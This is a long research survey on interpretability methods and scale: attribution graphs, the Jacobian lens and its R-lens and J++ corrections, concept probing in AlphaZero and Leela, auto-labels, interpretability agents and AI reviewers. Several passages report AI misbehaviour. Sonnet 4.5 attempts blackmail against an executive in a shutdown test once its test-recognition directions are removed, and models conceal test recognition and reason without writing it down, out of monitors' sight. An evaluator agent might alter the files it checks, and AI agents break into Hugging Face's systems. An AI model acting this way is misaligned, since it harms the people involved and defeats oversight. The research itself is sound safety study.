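Languages shared the most features in the middle layers of the models. The overlap was higher in Haiku than in the smaller model, and it increased most clearly between languages that do not share an alphabet, such as English and Chinese. Judging from the smaller model alone would therefore have overstated how separately the larger one handles each language. But with only two models to compare, the difference could come from training data or the transcoders as well as size, since a finer dictionary may split one shared feature into a version for each language.

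### What a successful case can show

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The cases they describe come from that quarter, and even in these they say they captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. They call the cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample".

The rabbit couplet refutes the claim that language models never plan ahead, but it can't establish what is typical, because the method does not fail at random. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that half of a model's behaviours have tidy mechanisms and half have messy ones. If graphs give a satisfying result for 45% of the tidy ones and 5% of the messy ones, the overall success rate is

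0.5 × 0.45 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 25%

and 90% of the successes are tidy. Readers of the published cases would conclude that nearly everything in the model is tidy, when only half of it is.

The bias also favours mechanisms that the tool can represent. In Haiku's circuit for antonyms, a key step works by changing where attention heads attend, which a graph with frozen attention cannot show. Lindsey and colleagues noticed the missing step because they knew the task well. In an unfamiliar task, they might have mistaken the visible part of the circuit for the whole.

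An agent's report of clean circuits needs to include the number of failed attempts. Lindsey's group chose its labels and feature groups before measuring the effects of interventions. This guards against fitting the explanation to the result, but it does not make the chosen prompts representative.

### What the Jacobian lens computes

Attribution graphs require a transcoder, which takes a lot of compute to train, and an hour or two of human attention for each prompt. In July 2026, Anthropic published a much less demanding method, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026). The lens turns an activation in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words.

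An older method, the logit lens, applies W_U directly to an intermediate activation, as if the model stopped there. This works in late layers, but earlier layers store information in different directions from the ones the final layer uses. The J-lens first translates between them. For a given layer ℓ, researchers consider a tiny change to the activation h at one token and calculate how the final vector would change at that token and every later one. They average this over many positions and 1,000 texts:

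J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The word scores for an activation are W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ), where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation would, on average, make the model more likely to write now or later. Averaging over many texts is meant to separate what the activation stands for from its role in any one text.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". The lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to "6". When Claude Opus 4.5 was given (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. In another couplet, the planned rhyme was "fight", and replacing it with "light" changed the ending from "coming fight" to "morning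 light". A different method therefore found planned rhymes in a later Claude model, which makes it much less likely that the planning in Haiku was an artefact of the transcoder.

About 25 of the directions the lens identifies are active at a time, and together they account for less than 10% of the variation in activations. To test whether they matter, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues used another method to find directions for unspoken intermediate steps, then split each into a part that the lens can read and a remainder. The readable part held roughly 10% to 15% of the variation. Swapping it changed the answer as predicted in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the remainder. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers kept the readable part from changing in response. A sparse autoencoder could therefore reproduce 90% of the variation in an activation and still miss most of what determines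 the answer.

These results support, within limits, the expectation that concepts are directions. The researchers also took a single direction, such as the one for France, and swapped it for another country's in prompts about the capital, the language and the continent. The swap should have changed every answer. Across countries, animals, months and number words, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 at double strength. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. The lens has one direction per token in the vocabulary, so it can miss a concept that has no one-token name.

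The paper's title refers to a theory of human consciousness, but the method does not depend on that theory. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the theory for general readers. Anthropic asked Neel Nanda for a public review, *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (2026), in which he accepted that models store intermediate steps in something like a working memory and regarded the lens as a rough approximation to it. He considered a simpler explanation of the swaps, in which "France" and "Paris" share a general direction for Frenchness, so that changing one also changes the other. If so, swapping the intermediate step and swapping the answer should work at the same depth. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate step took effect clearly earlier, which counts against this explanation. On some prompts in Nanda's own replication with Qwen 3.6 27B, the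 two swaps worked about equally well.

Nanda rates the lens as good for suggesting hypotheses but less good for confirming them, and warns that it is easy to read too much into such results after the fact. The lens lists ten words for every token and layer, so a reader who wants a particular interpretation has many words to choose from.

The replication also shows how much a reading depends on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which stand for a whole phrase. On ambiguous lines, such as a sentence that might be prose or verse, Nanda and two students found tokens meaning "what does it mean" in the middle layers. Steering against these tokens made the model worse at working out the context. English models may have a similar representation that the lens cannot show because no single token expresses it.

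### Correcting the lens

In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers, the J-lens produced mostly noise. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues did not know whether these layers held nothing the model could put into words or the lens failed to read what was there. *R-Lens* (2026), a post on the AI Alignment Forum, attributes the noise to the lens, because its calculation runs backwards from the final layer and errors build up along the way.

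The R-lens changes how that backward calculation treats the nonlinear parts of the model. For example, a SwiGLU neuron multiplies two readings of the residual stream. If they are 3 and 2, the output is 6, but multiplying each reading by its gradient credits each with 6, or 12 in total. The R-lens splits the output evenly, crediting each reading with 3. It also holds constant the factor by which the model normalises its activations and the slope-changing part of each neuron's activation function.

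On the prompt "The capital of the country where sushi originated is", the corrected lens showed "Japan" at layer 2, while the original showed it only at layer 14. Removing the corrected direction for an intermediate step also usually lowered accuracy more than removing the original direction, which suggests that the new readings reflect content the model uses. Early layers therefore contain readable content, but it is a separate question whether many parts of the model can use it, as they seem to use content in the middle layers.

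The R-lens had no advantage over the original lens in the smallest dense model or the smallest mixture-of-experts model tested. In the others its advantage grew with size, and it was largest in DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. The original lens therefore misses more in larger models. A researcher who used the original lens to compare models of different sizes could mistake a growing error in the tool for a change in how models work.

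Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that the J-lens also has a fault in how it averages, because it gives every token position equal weight even though some contribute very noisy gradients. Their J++ lens sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each, and learns how to weight them, which mostly means discarding the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens corrections and filters out spurious words. They report that it finds intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier version, but present the work as preliminary.

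An attempt to use the original lens on much smaller models fits this diagnosis. *J-Lens*, a 2026 LessWrong post by a self-described beginner, compared it with the logit lens on GPT-2 small and medium. The J-lens did worse at all 11 layers of the small model and at 22 of 23 in the medium one. Leaving out the first 32 token positions improved its early-layer results about twentyfold, as one would expect if a few positions spoil the average, but it still did worse than the logit lens. This is weak evidence about small models, because the J-lens was fitted on at most 150 texts and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. Methods that work on large models can also fail on small ones, so a failed reading is not enough to conclude that small models have no working memory.

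### Unwritten reasoning and test recognition

The lens lets researchers study reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Safety researchers care about this because many of them monitor models by reading their chain of thought, the reasoning written before the answer. Nanda expects larger and more capable models to do more reasoning in a single pass through their layers, which would leave less for monitors to read.

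The available measurements support this only weakly. In 50 questions that required an unspoken intermediate step, swapping the step changed the answer as predicted in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three models, and in 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. That difference, 27 questions against 35, could be chance, or the lens might fit Haiku less well. In a second experiment, the researchers asked models to think about a topic, such as citrus fruit, while copying an unrelated sentence. The topic appeared in the lens more often in larger models, although their written output showed no sign of it.

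Removing the ten strongest lens directions at each token tests which abilities depend on them. In the most severe version, Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on questions with an unspoken step fell almost to zero, while its answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions hardly changed. Accuracy on mathematics problems fell much less when the model wrote out its working. Most predictions on everyday text stayed the same. Average prediction loss can therefore fail to reveal serious damage to reasoning, as has been suspected with sparse autoencoders.

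Results so far give weaker support for reading unwritten reasoning from a smaller model. A commenter on Nanda's review described testing whether the lens could detect when Qwen2.5-7B had silently followed a hint. The lens scored 0.746 and a simple word-frequency method scored 0.690, a gap too small to meet the success criterion fixed in advance.

A model can recognise a test without writing that it has. This could undermine safety evaluations, since a model that knows it is being watched may behave better than it otherwise would. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which an assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Before the model wrote anything, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail", but also "fake" and "fictional". The researchers removed the directions for 28 tokens like "fake" and "fictional" and ran six versions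 of the scenario 30 times each.

| | Normal model | Directions removed |
|---|---|---|
| Wrote that the scenario was a test | 71% | 3% |
| Attempted blackmail | 0 of 180 | 13 of 180 |

Nanda doubts this interpretation because removing the direction for "fake" also makes the model less likely to write "fake", and not writing that it is in a test may itself change how the model acts. The normal runs provide a partial check, because Sonnet wrote nothing about a test in about 52 of them and attempted blackmail in none of those. If not mentioning the test were enough to produce the altered model's 7% blackmail rate, the chance of seeing no attempts in 52 runs would be about 2%. So the removal probably did more than stop the model from mentioning the test, though it may also have impaired the model's judgement in some other way.

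This experiment used only Sonnet 4.5, and Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues say they do not know how the workspace changes with model size. Lens readings show that other models also have suspicions they do not write down. When an auditor gave Opus 4.5 fabricated search results, the model ignored them without comment, while the lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud". Such examples establish that large models can recognise a set-up without mentioning it. But the researchers selected these audits for discussion, so the examples do not establish how often any model does this or whether the frequency changes with size.

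## Evidence from chess systems that outplay people

More capable language models are usually larger, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in their internals comes from size or ability. Chess programs let researchers study high ability in small networks. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on it, can beat any human player. Leela's network has 109 million parameters, slightly fewer than GPT-2 small, and the dimensions of AlphaZero's layers imply just over 20 million. If models become harder to interpret once they pass human ability, as Olah's curve suggests, the effect should appear in these programs.

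Both programs combine a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network gives each legal move a probability and estimates who will win, and the search uses these outputs to explore continuations before choosing a move. Their superhuman strength comes from the combination. Leela's network alone, run once per position, reaches a rating above 2600 on the website Lichess, which is very strong but not beyond the best people. Studies of the network without search are therefore a weaker test of superhuman ability than the programs' results suggest.

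### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero learned only from games against itself, so it could not have copied its concepts from people. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in its network. They defined a concept as anything a program can compute from a position, such as whether the player to move has both bishops. They took more complex concepts, such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), from the code of the chess engine Stockfish 8, and wrote 116 others themselves.

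For each concept, they calculated its value c in 100,000 positions from human games and recorded AlphaZero's activations z, which number 16,384 per layer. They then fitted a probe

g(z) = w·z + b

choosing w and b so that g(z) was close to c while most of the weights in w stayed at zero. For yes-or-no concepts, they converted g(z) into a probability. They scored most other probes on new positions by r², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. Repeating this at every layer and at many points in training showed where and when each concept became readable. Probes on the raw board and on an untrained network served as controls.

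Many concepts were barely readable from AlphaZero's network until about training step 32,000 of 1 million, then quickly became easier to read. From step 64,000, a probe halfway through the network could predict Stockfish's overall score with an r² above 0.75, according to the 2021 preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*.

McGrath's group also tested how well a few concepts predicted AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material (the value of the pieces on the board) and space mattered first, from about training step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility became important mainly after step 32,000. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author, compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero before seeing the other results. He thought that the version from step 16,000 evaluated material poorly, while later versions differed mainly in how well they handled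 king safety. His assessment, based only on the games, supports the order that the statistical analysis found.

The concepts developed similarly in a second training run, but this did not guarantee similar play. In a standard position from the Ruy Lopez opening, two of four runs gave about 90% probability to one reply, while the other two strongly favored another. Many human experts consider the two replies equally good.

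The probes left much of the network unexplained. Most concepts became no easier to read after about the halfway layer. The later layers might be choosing moves or computing features that the researchers had not listed. McGrath and colleagues also split the activations into recurring patterns without using human concepts, but they could not explain most of the patterns in later layers.

Some concepts also became harder to read from AlphaZero's network as it improved. Probes for Stockfish's threat score got better and then worse as AlphaZero trained, and after step 100,000 Stockfish's material score became less predictable from later layers. The network's size was fixed, so this is fairly direct evidence that greater ability can make some human concepts fit a network less well. But the network might still have represented these concepts in a nonlinear form that the probes could not read.

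A high score shows only correlation, since the network might track something that usually accompanies the concept. Interventions could help, but McGrath and colleagues point out that it is hard to change one chess concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king, moving the queen out of danger puts the king in check.

### Extracting concepts that people may lack

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) used a four-step method to look for concepts that AlphaZero uses but people do not.

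1. Choose positions. They compared two versions of AlphaZero, one considerably stronger than the other, and kept positions where the two preferred different moves. These positions were likely to involve ideas that AlphaZero learned late.
2. Extract a vector. From each position, they took the continuation that AlphaZero's search preferred and several worse ones. They looked for a vector v, with few non-zero entries, that satisfied v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ at every step t, where z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations along the better and worse continuations. The vector then represents something that the better plan has more of. For plans that work by avoiding something, they reversed the inequality.
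3. Check that the concept is teachable. They found other positions that fitted v and used some of them to train an earlier version of AlphaZero, which had agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of such positions. They then tested this student on the rest. Training on these positions helped more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The requirement that the student not already know the concept removed 97.6% of the candidates.
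4. Check that the concept is new. They ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games through the network. They kept v only if the activations from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct it more accurately. This removed 27.1% of the remaining candidates.

At these rates, about 175 of every 10,000 candidates would remain. The novelty test compares only positions from games, so it cannot detect ideas that people had but never played.

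### What four grandmasters learned

The participants were Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, whom the 2023 preprint of *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* thanks by name. Each player first tried to solve four puzzles per concept, for three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same puzzles, without a name or description of the concepts. Finally, they tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

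| Grandmaster | Correct before study | Correct after study | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Overall, the share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. (The paper gives the fourth player's gain as 6 points, which would fit 7 correct answers out of 16.) Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed level on three and fell on two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but eight gains and two losses with that average imply a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain is probably still real, but the evidence is weaker than the paper suggests.

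In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, which provoked a pawn move, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later and still stand better. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would lose. After seeing the solution, the grandmaster called the move "clever" and explained why it worked. The grandmaster solved none of the four puzzles on this concept before training and two of four afterward.

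The grandmasters' scores may have risen because studying AlphaZero's solutions encouraged them to look for surprising moves, rather than because they learned the specific concepts. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this but think it less likely with players who routinely look for such moves. The experiment with student networks used training on random positions as a control, but the one with grandmasters had no control. A better test would have other grandmasters study AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles.

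The scores also don't always reflect what a player understood. In one case, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move before any study but missed an important idea behind it. Schut and colleagues noted in the preprint that players sometimes mentioned the correct move in their comments and then chose a different one.

Even the researchers struggled to say what the puzzles for a concept had in common, so the grandmasters may have learned to use ideas that nobody could state. That would be enough to play better chess, but someone reviewing an interpretability agent's work also has to judge whether a particular vector represents the idea and causes the move.

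### Testing for look-ahead in Leela

In chess, researchers can also guess a mechanism in advance. Programmers have long written look-ahead into chess engines, so Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, knew to look for it in Leela's network. This transformer treats each of the 64 squares like a token, and it scores a move using only the final vectors at the squares where the move starts and ends. Jenner's group guessed that the network would also store future moves on their start or end squares.

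To find positions that require look-ahead, researchers started with 900,000 puzzles and kept 22,500 that Leela's network solved but a weaker version did not. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then patched activations from Leela's run on the changed board into its run on the original.

If each player's turn counts as one move, the third move is the player's next move after the opponent's reply. Patching the third move's end square at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability from 50% to 13%. The researchers would expect this if the network used the third move to choose the first. Among the other squares, the most influential one in each puzzle had an average effect of only 0.55. This comparison excluded the square the researchers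 had changed and the first move's end square, which matter for other reasons.

They also found an attention head that often carries information from the end square of the third move back to the end square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million attention weights per position, and setting only the weight for this connection to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. A simple probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy.

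The result for squares is especially persuasive because it confirmed a prediction. The researchers noticed the head's behaviour only after patching every head, but they then used the ablation to test their explanation of it.

Jenner and colleagues call their findings an existence proof and do not suggest that Leela looks ahead in every position. Their filtering also favoured sacrifices. In 83% of the puzzles they kept, the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a piece, compared with 47% in the original set. The effects were weaker in the other puzzles.

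Two follow-up studies extend the result and show limits on what it can predict. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers several lines of play, in ways that depend heavily on the position. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeated Jenner's tests on "forgotten" puzzles, where the network loses the correct move, and concluded that learned preferences can override look-ahead. Someone who correctly identified the look-ahead mechanism could therefore still predict the wrong move.

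### How far the analogy with language models goes

Chess made these studies unusually easy to check. Stockfish could label 100,000 positions for king safety, and each puzzle came with a known best line, so Jenner's group knew which future moves to look for. Each token corresponded to a square, so they also knew where to look. But no program can reliably label texts by whether the writer intends to deceive, and open-ended questions rarely have a single best sequence of steps for answering them.

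A chess engine can independently confirm that a bishop move is best, but not that a particular vector made AlphaZero choose it. Research on language models often has no independent check on either the model's output or the explanation for it.

McGrath and colleagues argue that if human concepts appear in a system that never saw human data, they will probably appear in other systems. This is encouraging for interpreting language models, which learn largely from human text. But the rules of chess force any strong player to keep track of things like checks and captures, and people have studied the game for centuries. Human concepts may fit less well in areas that people understand poorly. The chess networks are also small, so they provide no evidence about how a trillion-parameter model organises its concepts.

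### Whether people need new words

Unfamiliar concepts would be easier to discuss if they had names. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, start from the premise that people and machines have different concepts, and propose new words that both can use. These words should be general enough to reuse but specific enough to be informative. As a demonstration, they introduced one word that controls the length of a language model's responses and another that makes them more varied.

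The grandmaster study is the best reply so far, because the players improved by studying examples without learning any new words. But this may work only for experts who are used to learning from puzzles. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026) summarises the magazine's objection that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles, and that scientists would want to explain their methods to colleagues. Schut and colleagues accept that a truly new concept may need a new term, because describing it in existing words will make it sound like existing ideas.

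Hewitt and colleagues have shown that new words can help people control a model, but not yet that a new word can teach people a concept they lack, because their demonstration used length and variety, which people already understand. A stronger test would resemble the grandmaster study but add a control group. It would check whether people who learned a word for an unfamiliar concept could predict the model's behaviour in new cases better than people who had studied the same number of unrelated examples.

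## Judging interpretability work done by AI systems

No tool can check an explanation of a neural network the way a chess engine checks a move. When researchers have believed a wrong explanation, they have usually needed a control experiment to find the mistake. Many of these controls work the same way on models of any size, so people can use them to judge an AI system's explanations of models they have never studied themselves.

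### Explanations that failed

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) describes an early case in which a neuron's apparent meaning changed with the dataset. Each dataset covers a narrow range of English, so the sentences that activate a neuron most can share a theme that the neuron does not track in general. Repeating the labelling on other text exposed the error. This control works for models of any size because it only requires running more text through the model. But a larger model handles more kinds of text, so agreement between two datasets leaves more kinds untested.

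A simplified version of a model can mislead researchers in a similar way. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained two-layer transformers to close brackets in the right order, using 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep. After "([", for example, the next closing bracket must be "]". They then simplified the second layer's attention head by keeping only the directions in which its queries and keys varied most. With just four directions, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns from the training data. On new patterns, the original stayed almost perfectly accurate but the simplified model often made different predictions, so a researcher who had studied only those four directions would have underestimated how well the original handled new patterns.

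Friedman and colleagues also tried a simplification with the opposite fault, in which the head attended only to its highest-scoring token. This version matched the original on new patterns, but on brackets nested more deeply than in training it did slightly better than the original, which was about 75% accurate. Testing only on new patterns would therefore have revealed the first fault but not this one.

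The control in this case was to test on inputs unlike the training data. Lieberum's group used the same control on the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla, giving its compressed heads random letters in place of A, B, C and D. The comparison is in principle no harder to run on a large model, but suitable inputs are harder to find. Friedman's group knew exactly what their training data left out because they had generated it themselves. Developers train large models on much of the public internet, and outsiders rarely know what the data contained.

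Automated scores can also be high for explanations that reveal nothing about what a model learned in training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that SAEs for random transformers score about as well as SAEs for trained ones across a wide range of Pythia sizes. A random network still passes on information about which token it received, so an SAE can find a feature for the word "Tuesday", and a language model can describe that feature correctly. Researchers can control for this by running the whole procedure on a randomised copy of the model. Making the copy takes little compute at any size, but training a second SAE takes about as much as training the first, so the control requires a lot of compute for large models.

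### Automated labels in other languages

SAE dictionaries contain too many features for people to label by hand, so a language model reads the texts that most strongly activate a feature and writes a short label, such as "political leaders". In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) tested whether such labels still hold when the same content appears in another form. Serbian suits this test because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other without changing the wording or meaning.

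Karne ran 300 translated sentences through Gemma 3 27B with ready-made SAEs. Karne selected features that had labels describing content and were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version, then counted how often those features failed to activate on other versions of the sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
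| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In deeper layers, the features became more reliable in English and less reliable in Serbian. The two alphabets gave almost the same result at layer 16 but differed by 9 points at layer 53. The labels did not show these differences. The order of the columns fits how common each form probably is in training text. English is the main language of more than 40% of web pages, Russian of about 6% to 7%, and Serbian of less than 0.3%.

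Karne found the same order in the 1-billion and 12-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, and in both the disadvantage of Cyrillic grew with depth. Someone who had learned where labels fail in the smallest model would have known where to look for failures in a model 27 times larger. The expectation held across these sizes, but all three models come from one family, and the study did not repeat the label test on another family.

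The figures probably exaggerate how much worse Serbian does than English and Russian, because the study included only features that were active in those two languages. The comparison between alphabets does not have this problem. Karne also recorded features only at the last token of each sentence, so a feature for political leaders could have been active earlier in the sentence and still counted as a miss. Sometimes a more general feature may have been active instead. The misses show that a label is an unreliable guide to when its feature will be active, but they do not show that the model failed to understand the Serbian text.

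### How agents explain circuits

An interpretability agent chooses its own experiments rather than only labeling features. The system in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* runs on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. It receives 20 prompts for a task and a list of the components in the circuit, and studies one component at a time. In each round it reads the latest results, writes three to five hypotheses, and chooses the next experiments from tools such as activation patching and the logit lens. To test ideas about an attention head in the indirect object identification (IOI) circuit, for instance, it wrote new prompts with verbs other than "gave" and with companies in place of people. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component.

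A second model compared the agent's explanations with published ones for six circuits, in models from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA. By this measure, the agent, which could design its own experiments, did fairly well but not consistently better than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

The measure was unreliable. Claude could list the heads in the IOI circuit and their roles without running any experiments, and for other circuits it could sometimes guess a mechanism close to the published one. To check whether the agent used its evidence, the researchers mixed scrambled data into its results for the IOI circuit. Accuracy fell substantially once more than 70% of the results were scrambled, so the agent did not rely on memory alone. Below that level accuracy hardly changed, either because the agent remembered the circuit or because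 it could filter out the scrambled data.

Some of the published answers were also doubtful. Earlier researchers had labelled one head in Pythia 160M a previous-token head, but in 150 varied texts the previous token received the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that correctly rejected this label would have lost marks.

*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* therefore proposes a test that needs no published answer. It scores how well a system has sorted attention heads into groups with a shared function. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output. The researchers swapped the weights that determine where a head attends, then separately those that determine what it copies. Scores run from −1 to 1 and are higher when heads are more interchangeable within groups than between them. For the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, random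 groups scored −0.28, the published groups 0.21, and the agent's groups 0.03 on average.

Since the swap test needs no known answer, reviewers could use it on an unfamiliar model. A circuit of n heads has

n(n − 1) / 2

pairs to swap, which is 153 for the 18 heads tested in GPT-2 small and 2,016 for a 64-head circuit in LLaMA. The number of swaps depends on the size of the circuit rather than the size of the model, though each swap still requires running the model. The test shows whether heads belong together, but a group of interchangeable heads could still have the wrong description.

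### Correct answers without causal tests

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, avoided memorised answers by using 84 small transformers built to follow known programs. One of them calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". Because the researchers had the programs, they knew what each of the 163 components did. Their agent observes a component, proposes a role for it, and tests the proposal with an intervention. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent can try again, with up to three attempts in total.

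They ran the agent on four language models. Human raters also scored a small sample from 0 to 2 for how soundly the agent planned its tests. The last column comes from a separate trial on a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B, an ordinary trained language model.

| Model running the agent | Component role correct | Task correct | Code ran without error | Soundness of test plans | Correct on Llama 3 8B |
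|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 63% | 52% | 1.71 | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 75% | 93% | 1.24 | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 83% | 80% | 1.41 | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 67% | 25% | 62% | 0.71 | Not tested |

All four models scored above 44%, which is what always choosing the most common of the five roles would have scored. The three strongest nearly always proposed hypotheses that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, when the agent planned a test that covered only part of its hypothesis or wrote code that did not run. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but only about half of its code ran, compared with nearly all of Claude's.

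Khan and colleagues also gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without prescribing a procedure. It identified the task correctly about 77% of the time, the same rate as their own agent. But it ran a causal test in only 15 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from examples without loading the model. A reviewer who saw only the final answers could not have told the tested explanations from the guesses. Guessing often works for small programs like these, but it is likely to be less reliable for an unfamiliar mechanism in a large model.

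The results for Llama 3 8B support this concern. Gemini was the best at identifying tasks in the small transformers, but it got seven of Llama's ten components wrong, often because it mistook signals that accompany the answer for causes of it. Ten components is a small sample, but the gap between Gemini and Claude is large. So an agent's performance on small artificial models can be a poor guide to how reliable it is on an ordinary model.

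Developers have since released stronger models, so these error rates are probably out of date. Stronger models may also be better at guessing, which would make an untested explanation harder to recognise.

### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems can also do some of the checking. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) built an evaluator that reads an interpretability report, runs its code, tries to reproduce the results, and tests whether the findings hold on new data or models. They tried it on 30 pieces of research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 written by people. Half of the AI-produced pieces were replications of published studies, and the other half were answers to open-ended questions.

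The evaluator agreed with human experts on more than 80% of checklist items. It found 67 of the 87 problems the experts had found, and 51 they had missed. When it could read the material but not run code, agreement fell to about 45%, partly because it gave too much of the work a failing grade. A polished report is therefore weak evidence for the results in it, and running the code is worth the effort.

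More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility fault. In one replication, an agent reported a correlation of 0.66 between its circuit's scores and the full model's, but repeating the work gave 0.72. The agent had calculated the correlation on only some of the examples. The circuits overlapped, so a reviewer who asked only whether the finding looked plausible would probably have missed the fault.

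The 51 extra problems may include false alarms, because the evaluator ran three times and failed an item if any run failed it. This rule catches more real faults but also raises more false alarms. The human raters gave the evaluator's assessments more than 4.7 out of 5, but these raters were three of the paper's authors. In early trials, Bai and colleagues noticed that the evaluator might change the files it was supposed to check, so they restricted its access and monitored the files for changes.

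Deciding which research is worth doing may be harder to automate. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* (August 2026), which asks a model to choose the better of two research proposals. Across 92 pairs, the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. If each pair counts once, 60% is about 55 correct choices. Guessing would give 46 on average, with a standard deviation of

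√(92 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.8

so the best model was less than two standard deviations above chance, and picking the best of several models makes a lucky score more likely. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

*TASTE* covers proposals for safety research in general, so it does not measure how well a model judges a finished explanation of a circuit. Its results and those from Bai's group suggest that AI systems are currently more useful for checking whether somebody carried out an experiment properly than for deciding whether the experiment was a good idea.

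### The argument from present intuitions

The argument that present intuitions will help people judge AI interpretability work has four premises.

1. People will have too little time to check everything, so they will rely partly on what seems plausible.
2. Present intuitions are right often enough about current models to be informative.
3. Enough of them will remain true of stronger models.
4. Reviewers who have them will catch errors that routine checks miss.

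Reviewers are already short of time. After OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, outside investigators had more evidence than they could read. In *Behind the Curtain*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote the investigators as saying they had to "heavily delegate our analysis to often-unreliable AI agents". That investigation concerned what the agents did and wrote, but interpretability reviewers have the same problem. The experts in Bai's study took 2.2 hours per project, so a thousand projects would take one person more than a working year.

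Today's intuitions are informative about current models, but how informative depends on the claim. It is reasonable to expect name-mover heads in a new transformer, but much less reasonable to expect them in a particular layer. Researchers have also changed their minds about how readable neurons are, so expert agreement is not strong evidence that an intuition is right.

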